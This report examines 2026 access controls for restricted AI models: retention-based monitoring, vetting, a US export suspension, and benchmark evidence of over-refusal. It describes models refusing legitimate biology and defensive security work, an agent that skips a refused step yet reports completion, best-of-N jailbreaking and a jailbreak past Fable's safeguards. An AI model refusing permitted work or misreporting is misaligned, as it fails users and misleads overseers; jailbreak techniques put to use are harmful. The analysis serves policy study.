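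### Mythos inside a product

Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers can use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security without joining the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced this option with Mythos 5 on 21 August, and Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* notes that Claude Security would reject a request to carry out an attack, such as stealing data.

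Limiting the product to finding and repairing flaws still leaves some risk. A dishonest customer could scan open-source code that thousands of other companies run and use the description of an unknown flaw to attack them. This is safer than direct access to the model, because the customer would have to write the exploit themselves or find another model to do it.

Anthropic applies the same principle to products that other companies build. It calls a product "constrained" if the product's customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. In October Anthropic was not yet reviewing constrained products, but by 2 December it was accepting applications for defensive ones if data retention was on. It still did not accept products whose customers could prompt the model themselves.

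### Why monitoring conflicts with privacy

Many banks, hospitals and law firms have zero data retention agreements with AI developers, which means the developer keeps no copy of their prompts or the model's outputs. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began keeping all prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts promised zero retention. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Forrester told corporate clients that using either model voided the promise for that traffic and that they could not opt out.

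Anthropic argues that some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. As a hypothetical illustration, if a classifier misses one version in 200 and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who sends 300 versions has about a 78% chance of getting at least one through. A system that deletes each request after examining it will treat the 300 attempts as unrelated.

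That example alone does not justify storing the text of prompts, because a developer could instead count each account's blocked requests and suspend the account after the tenth. Stored text becomes important when an attacker divides a job into harmless-looking parts or spreads it over several accounts, because the classifier may then block nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that the company had seen attackers steal business customers' login credentials. Such theft is hard to detect unless someone can compare an account's behaviour with its past.

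By default, Anthropic lets nobody read the stored data. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The company says it does not train on business customers' data without their permission.

Many customers had obligations that conflicted with letting Anthropic store and review their data. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its clients, change contracts and audit the storage. Some rules also restrict who may read legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, even if Anthropic chooses its reviewers carefully.

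### Two substitutes for retention

OpenAI announced an alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called it an immediate "competitive wedge" between the companies. The system keeps prompts and responses in storage that the customer controls, and automated software looks for patterns across them. If it finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account. Customers can choose to share the underlying text if they want to appeal.

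Anthropic followed on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It too keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's own keys if they wish. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observed that the customer now has to find people to deal with the alerts.

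Both systems work well when an outsider breaks into an honest customer's account, because the customer wants to know about the break-in, but they are less suited to cases where the customer is the attacker. OpenAI at least receives a signal it can act on, although it would have to judge the case without seeing the text. Anthropic says its system lets it detect and respond to misuse, but its announcement describes flags going to the customer and does not explain what Anthropic learns. Storing each customer's data separately could also make it harder to recognise an attack spread across several companies' accounts.

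OpenAI's promise of zero retention depends partly on its continuing judgement of the customer. In its developer documentation of 23 November, OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after written notice. In one arrangement, OpenAI stores the customer's data in encrypted form and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. In another, which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read flagged conversations.

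Anthropic had hoped to make its system broadly available in the autumn, but it was still not generally available on 2 December. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention. Eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero retention could keep it for Mythos 5.2. In June, Anthropic had argued that models of this class were too dangerous to run without stored data, but by November it was letting some customers run its strongest cyber model without it, and with looser safeguards.

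These customers are probably among those Anthropic knows best, which lowers the risk of deliberate misuse but not of stolen credentials, one of the company's reasons for retention. OpenAI is stricter with GPT-6 Cyber, which customers with zero retention can use only after setting up Private Safety Processing.

### Waiting times, rejections and appeals

OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA. Without the number of applicants, this figure doesn't show how hard it is to get in. OpenAI's help page doesn't list an approval rate or waiting time. It has instructions for approved users to report a wrongly blocked request, but none for rejected applicants to challenge the decision.

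Anthropic's page gives more detail about waiting times. In October, the company aimed to answer every application within seven business days. By December, its target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. Applicants who already qualify for a lower access level get it while they wait for a higher one. Approved customers who reach Mythos through another company's cloud service wait about five more business days.

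A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The page describes no separate appeal and, like OpenAI's, gives no approval rate. Reapplying helps someone who uploaded the wrong certificate, but it does little for a firm rejected because of its country or clients, since the firm has nothing to correct. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

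### What vetting cannot show

The evidence in an application covers past work, so it can't rule out later misuse. A public credit for finding a flaw shows that a tester is skilled, but skilled people also carry out attacks. A government agency could meet Anthropic's requirements by registering a company, waiting a year, hiring two certified testers and arranging a real contract. The requirements would make this slow and expensive, which would offer some protection against criminals who want access quickly, but much less against an agency that already runs front companies.

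Much of the evidence is also self-reported. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they run background checks and control their devices, and to confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance. A false statement gives Anthropic grounds to end access, but the company has to discover it first. OpenAI goes further for GPT-6 Cyber by verifying the customer's security setup before it turns the model on.

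The developer may know little about the people who use the model. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the applicant. An administrator can then add colleagues without a new application, up to the limit for that level of access. For Red Team Access, these colleagues must belong to the team named in the application and meet the security requirements, so Anthropic relies on the employer to have hired honest people. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation. A dishonest employee has a valid account, a hardware key and an approved internet address, so only monitoring could distinguish their work from a colleague's. If they also handle the firm's alerts, they may be the first to see an alert about their own activity.

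The limit on users is one of the few controls that do not depend on anyone's honesty. A firm with 75 people approved for Red Team Access has fewer people to supervise and fewer accounts to protect than it would with 5,000. If an organisation exceeds the limit in Anthropic's console, all of its workspaces lose the programme's access until the number of users falls.

To judge how well vetting works, outsiders would need to know how many approved users later lost access for misuse and how many harmful applicants the checks rejected. Neither company's programme page gives these figures, and even complete records would leave out anyone who was never caught. Vetting also doesn't constrain people who never apply. Forrester predicted in June that the first document that security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts for bypassing its fallback to Opus.

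## Governments and access to restricted models

Developers normally decide who may use their models, but a government can overrule them. The US Commerce Department overruled Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, and the model became unavailable worldwide for about 18 days. Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model, became unavailable at the same time.

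### From launch to suspension

The US government was already involved when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic wrote that it was deploying Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government" and would consult officials about giving it to more organisations. A person close to the company said officials had also helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

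The government then learned that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about what followed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known.

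The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, while its other models kept working. On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday. Fortune (2026) reported that co-founder Tom Brown later met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei stayed out of the talks to reduce friction.

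### What the order required

The order was a letter from Lutnick to Amodei. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

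Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, can use one to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Unlike a general rule, the letter needs no public consultation. The bureau had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases in the letter. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this provision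 before.

In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models, but he did not explain how the services would use them. The restriction also went far beyond the countries in the regulation, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a hospital in Canada as well as an army in Russia.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The rule therefore covered many people living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Texas would still have had access. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately.

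Many people also use Fable through other companies' software. Anthropic then receives a request from the customer's program and may know nothing about the person who typed it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm's advice to clients, warned that customers might need their own controls, because a foreign employee could reach the model through an internal tool without knowing it. To serve only Americans, a company would first have had to trace all these routes.

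Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic knew which organisations they worked for. But large American firms employ foreign nationals, so limiting access to American firms would not have satisfied the order. When Lutnick later allowed some organisations to use Mythos again, he expressly exempted their foreign staff.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export law fits model weights fairly well, because anyone who receives the file has the technology. Fable's users send prompts and get answers, but they never receive the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

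The order relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether answering a prompt is a release. In 2016 the bureau said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

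Commerce could reply that access to a model is almost equivalent to having the model file, because foreign developers can copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one.

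Rozenshtein sets out a better argument for the government. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include a model's answer that helps someone build a hacking tool. This argument would justify controlling some answers, but to ban all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not stop the dangerous ones. Congress had also been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January and which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The bill suggests that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

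The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Four House members, two from each party, had already written to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology for control.

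Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-offs from other departments. This explains why the usual licensing review did not apply, but the four members had asked about a separate step in the statute.

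### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it without a licence to organisations named in an annex to his letter. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 organisations reportedly regained access, all of them American and involved in running or defending critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable stayed unavailable for a few more days.

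This order makes sense if officials trusted named organisations more than classifiers. The jailbreak also mattered less for Mythos because its approved users already had the cyber safeguards lifted.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

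The remedy suggests that nationality was not the main problem. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, and a better classifier stops both. Officials could withdraw a product quickly under export law, but only by describing a weakness in its safeguards as a problem of foreign access.

Anthropic also wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's own summary of CAISI's view. If it is accurate, it weakens the case for the suspension, because Kessler named CAISI when members of Congress asked who in the department assesses such risks.

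### The government's part in choosing users

After the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5, but it continued to coordinate with the government over which other Glasswing partners, including those in other countries, would get it back. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use the model.

In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to "a small set of vetted organizations". Since November, organisations have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through the company's two verification programmes. The government and Anthropic still jointly review applications for Specialized Access, the highest level of cyber access.

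US agencies were among the first to test the advanced security abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But Axios reported in June that OpenAI had called earlier government reviews of one of its models unsustainable.

Allied governments have less influence over access. The suspension cut off foreign organisations that had been using Mythos for defence, and the June approval restored access only for American organisations. Some allies take part in testing, and Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But a country's hospitals and power companies may still have to wait for access even if its institute has tested the model.

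### Sharing models before release

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining the most capable models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

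The text sets this at 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, although press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The difference is large in a staged release. If the scheme had existed when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, the government could have had the model from about 8 March, while the public got no model of that class until June. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, but the White House postponed a signing planned for May over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness.

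The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Commerce nevertheless imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later. The two actions are legally compatible because the order's statement applies only to that section and Commerce relied on the 2018 act. For a developer deciding whether to volunteer, however, the threat of restrictions makes the order's process voluntary mainly in name. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that his bureau could restrict the models of developers that stayed outside the process, and that companies were now aware of this.

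Officials presented the finished framework to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the talks. A source in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) says the framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", although both terms reportedly help determine which models it covers. Developers are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch and keep them in high-security environments during the review.

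The review might also restrict the developer's own employees. This would be one of the framework's more useful provisions, because a model can take unauthorised actions inside a laboratory before customers have access. Open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that worry US officials most, appear to be outside the framework. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

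Other testing arrangements exist alongside the order. In May, CAISI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments before deployment, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its models and safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing capacity for the testers' research. Models and safeguards need to be tested together because the Amazon finding concerned Fable's safeguards, and a benchmark of the model without them would have missed it.

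### Who should decide

The first argument for government involvement is the developer's conflict of interest. Forrester pointed out that Anthropic sets the safeguards that security teams around the world depend on "without any real public governance structure". Customers can complain or leave, but people whose hospital or bank is attacked don't have those options.

Governments may also know things that developers do not, such as which foreign services are trying to obtain a model. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of the risks of frontier models. Speed matters too. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the argument that if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, officials should stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. This is reasonable when the danger is serious and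 the evidence uncertain, but less convincing when a stop lasts more than two weeks and the government publishes no evidence.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, opposes the arrangement, calling it a "de facto licensing regime" and predicting that it would be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. *The Fable Fiasco*, also from R Street, adds that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as serial-numbered goods that inspectors can trace. Hosted models do have one chokepoint, the developer's servers, which is why the suspension took effect within hours. However, it could not separate the people it was aimed at from everyone else.

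Favouritism is a more serious concern. Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. However, the complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had little reason to help a political campaign against Anthropic. The evidence does not settle the motive, but a private letter without stated criteria makes it impossible to rule out a bad motive. Representative Gregory Meeks criticised policy made through private letters to individual companies for a similar reason.

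Businesses also need to know whether a model will remain available. If the account given to Reuters is right, officials approved Fable's release and reversed their decision within days. A company that had built a product on the model could not have foreseen this from any published rule.

Many of the critics still want a government role. Days before the suspension, Amodei had argued that government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in public view. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, wants binding rules. It also objects that only technology companies have seen the current rules.

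These proposals are better than leaving the decision to developers or repeating the June order. The government could publish its threshold for intervention, give the developer the evidence and a deadline for fixing the problem, and apply the same test to every model, all without revealing intelligence sources. By Anthropic's account, a uniform test alone would have changed the outcome in June, because weaker models that stayed on sale could find the same flaws.

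Equal rules for American companies would still leave access for users abroad unsettled. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the framework. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the British government did not respond.

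## What the safeguards cost users

On the day it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is a poor measure of how much the safeguards hinder users. Anthropic based it on "early data", so it must describe use before the general release. It also counts a session with thirty blocks the same as a session with one. Some people have since mistaken it for a false-positive rate.

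### What the average hides

Most people who used Fable 5 for writing, office work or ordinary programming encountered no blocks, but biologists encountered them constantly. In August Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". The average block rate stayed low because few sessions involve biology. Security staff had a similar problem. The software company Box pointed out in *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* that their sessions are not representative of overall use.

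The safeguards affected some kinds of work far more than others in tests by Vals AI, a firm that evaluates models on economically useful work. It first scored Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, then counted every refusal as a failure. The model's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so Fable must have declined more than a third of those questions. Vals AI also reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

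Other testers got rates between these extremes. Artificial Analysis, which tested the model before launch, saw it fall back on roughly 8% of tasks, most of them science questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that an AI agent carries out alone, reported a rate of about 35%. Benchmarks contain far more advanced science than everyday use does, so these rates overstate what a typical customer experienced, but they are a better guide than the 5% figure for a customer whose job resembles the test.

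### How interruptions add up in long tasks

A small chance of a block per request can become a large one over a long task. Anthropic's launch post does not include the number of requests in a session, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a session has 20 requests, blocks interrupt 5% of sessions, and each request has the same independent chance p of triggering a block. The chance of a session without a block is then (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.95, so p is about 0.26%. For an agent that makes 400 requests, the chance of avoiding a block falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so blocks would interrupt about 64% of such runs.

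In practice requests are not independent, mainly because blocks cluster by subject. Anthropic could report the same 5% rate if 4% of sessions concerned security or biology and almost all of them triggered a block, while the other 96% of sessions accounted for the remaining percentage point. An ordinary request would then have about a 0.05% chance of triggering a block, and an ordinary 400-request run would have about a 19% chance. A 400-request run on malware would almost certainly trigger one.

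During a long run, an agent also reads files and web pages, which can trigger a block even if the user's instructions were harmless. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the checks on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, cover memory, files, search results and connected tools. If Fable's checks work the same way, a coding agent could trigger one by opening a folder of security tests. The text would then stay in the conversation, where it could trigger further blocks.

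IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that some observers suspected the system also weighed a user's conversation history and profile. Anthropic had not published enough detail to confirm this. A business can only find out how often the safeguards will interrupt its work by running that work through the model.

### What users get after a block

The fallback works well on questions with short, known answers. In the Vals AI test, most of the science questions that Fable declined went to Opus 4.8, which answered them correctly, so the score with fallback stayed at 93%.

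The safeguards reduce performance more on longer tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. This comparison is rough, because the diverted tasks were different and may have been harder. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since diverting 35% of tasks would give a combined pass rate of about 21%, but the organisers reported 22.0%.

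Anthropic reported scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test for AI agents. The two models have the same weights, so the safeguards probably caused most of the difference, which is equivalent to about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos solved.

The safeguards deliberately cut off all help with offensive security. According to Box's reading of Anthropic's launch charts, Mythos 5 had a success rate of 88.4% in a test on Firefox flaws and 83.8% on CyberGym, which also tests work on software flaws. Fable 5, the public model, scored zero on both in a mode that blocked requests without passing them to Opus. Blocking these requests hinders criminals, but it also makes the public model useless for the main part of a contract penetration tester's job.

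A weaker answer can also cost more money. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs complained in SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5* that Fable cost twice the Opus rate but sent security questions to Opus anyway. This complaint applies less to API customers, who pay Fable's rate only if Fable starts to answer. Krell did his offensive security work on the older Opus 4.6, which had no classifier blocking cyber requests and so could be more useful to him than the newest model.

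Users of Fable 5.2 meet fewer blocks than Fable 5's users did, but each block now means a larger drop in capability, because Fable has improved while the fallback for cyber requests has stayed the same since June.

### Complaints from defenders and biologists

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable 5 handed routine incident response, detection and basic forensics tasks to Opus, according to longform.social, relaying a report by the security magazine CSO. Varin Khera, co-founder of SECStrike.ai, told SecurityWeek that his company's tests had triggered the safeguards far more often than 5% of the time. Terms as common as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly listed flaw, frequently set them off. By August, Axios reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models generally, not only Anthropic's.

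Biologists and doctors ran into blocks on even more basic material. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology had triggered the safeguards, IlSoftware.it reports. The plainest false positive is in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The day after launch, its writer asked Fable "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus. By publication, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic may have corrected the classifier, or the classifier may have treated identical requests differently.

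These cases show that false positives happened, but not how often, because people post about surprising refusals and not about the requests that went through. Many of the people SecurityWeek quoted also sell security products or services, and criticizing a famous model brings them publicity. But Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, also acknowledged the problem, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals.

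In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the cyber and biology filters sensitive and potentially frustrating, but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them and consistent in doing so. He objected much more strongly to the hidden limits on AI development work.

### Independent tests of refusals

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of defenders' requests, though it uses older models, all from 2024. Its 2,390 prompts came from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so everyone who wrote them had permission to do the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude refused the most (19.5%) and Llama the least (6.6%).

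The refusals fell mainly on work that matters during an attack.

| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | None |

The researchers counted vague, generic advice as a refusal and used text patterns to detect it, so the rates depend partly on what they classed as vague. They also tested models with trained refusals, while most of Fable's blocks come from separate classifiers. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

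A more lasting result is that models refused defenders more often when they claimed authorisation. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that made such a claim, for example by mentioning the "blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of the rest. People may have mentioned their authorisation when asking for riskier things, so the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the claim. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second attempt. Still, the researchers found no sign that stating a good reason helped.

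That result makes sense because attackers also claim to be authorised. It also supports trusted access programmes, which approve users beforehand instead of relying on unverified claims in a prompt. Defenders without that approval may gain nothing by truthfully saying they are authorised.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) measured how often defences added around a model rejected safe prompts. With one defence, called Self-Defend, Google's Gemma fully refused more than 50% of a set of safe questions close to safety boundaries. Rates were lower on ordinary questions. Some defences' refusal rates varied widely from one model to the next, so a rate measured on one company's system is a poor estimate for another's.

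There is less independent evidence on the restricted models. Besides the benchmark firms' figures for Fable 5, there is SecureBio's test, in which GPT-6 Astra answered about 95% of harmless biology requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models did. But it ran its safety evaluations without the system-level safeguards, so the results don't show the effect of the classifiers and monitors that customers encounter.

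### The later reductions

Anthropic has announced three cuts in Fable's blocks. Each has a different baseline, and all the numbers come from the company.

| Date (2026) | What fell | Reduction | Compared with | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Biology fallbacks | About 85% | Fable 5 at launch | Anthropic's testing across its products | Anthropic |
| 1 September | Cyber interventions per session | About 60% | Fable 5's previous safeguards | Claude Code, the company's programming tool | Anthropic |
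| 9 November | All blocks | About 55% | Fable 5.1 | Early testing on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | Help Net Security |

The three cuts can't be multiplied together, because the August cut (to 15% of blocks) applies only to biology, the September cut (to 40%) only to cybersecurity in one product, and the November cut (to 45%) to both subjects across three products. Multiplying them would give a false figure of 2.7% of blocks remaining, which would reduce interruptions from 5% of sessions to about 0.14%.

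None of the three figures measures the share of sessions interrupted, either. If a security analyst's session used to contain 30 blocks and now contains 13, blocks have fallen by more than half, but the number of interrupted sessions hasn't changed. This is likely when blocks cluster in a few people's work.

Even within one subject, the cuts are hard to combine. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were probably stricter just before September than at launch, because on 1 July Anthropic had added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. If, purely for illustration, this had raised interventions by half, a 60% cut would leave them only 40% below the June level. In biology, the 85% figure in the September post applied specifically to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, a narrower category than the "biology-related fallbacks" in the August post,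 so a virologist may have noticed no improvement.

Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Ignoring the small categories, these average to the November figure of 55% only if roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

The number of blocks can fall because a classifier has become more accurate or because the developer has changed the rules. Suppose 40 of 100 blocked requests ask the model to search code for flaws. If the developer decides to allow such searches, only 60 blocks remain, although the classifier is no better at telling a defender from an attacker. Part of the September cut came from a rule change of this kind. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 could search for flaws and its predecessor could not. In the same post, however, it described the change as 60% fewer "false positives", although the old rules had often required those searches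 to be blocked.

Users can also lower the count of blocks by switching models. A biologist who gives up on Fable and uses Opus instead no longer triggers Fable's blocks, which looks like progress to a developer measuring live traffic.

To separate these causes, a developer would have to run the old and new safeguards on the same requests and report how many harmful ones each let through and how many harmless ones each blocked. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. That would rule out the worst explanation for the November cut, but it is again the company's own assessment. Anthropic also wrote that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a model it considered less dangerous.

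### When a safeguard stops an agent

A person who gets an unhelpful answer can rephrase the question, but an agent working alone usually can't, or doesn't notice that it should. Campbell and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to analyse malware and then harden the infected system. If the model declines one step, the agent may leave the system exposed and still report that it has finished.

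Safeguards also interrupt agents doing work unrelated to security. Anthropic disclosed that its safeguards intervened in some tasks on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and that Fable 5 got zero on each of those tasks. Fable 5 scored 17.1% overall, below Opus 5's 26.9%. The published figures do not show how much of the difference came from the zeros.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a second reason for stopping a task, which is that the model may be exceeding its instructions. A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools for a customer, and halts activity that looks unauthorised. This can happen even when the customer has done nothing wrong. OpenAI warned that the monitor could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks that do not appear related to cybersecurity.

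In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but in the API the task stops. This makes the same false alarm much more disruptive for a company that runs agents overnight, particularly if its software does not save progress as it runs.

OpenAI did not report in its launch announcement how often the safeguards stop work by mistake. The nearest public figure is from its simulation of employees' coding tasks, where the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about once in 1,600 tasks. Some of those flags were correct, and the figure excludes less serious ones, so customers could see more or fewer interruptions. OpenAI said it expected Astra's cyber safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

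### Waiting for access and building on a moving target

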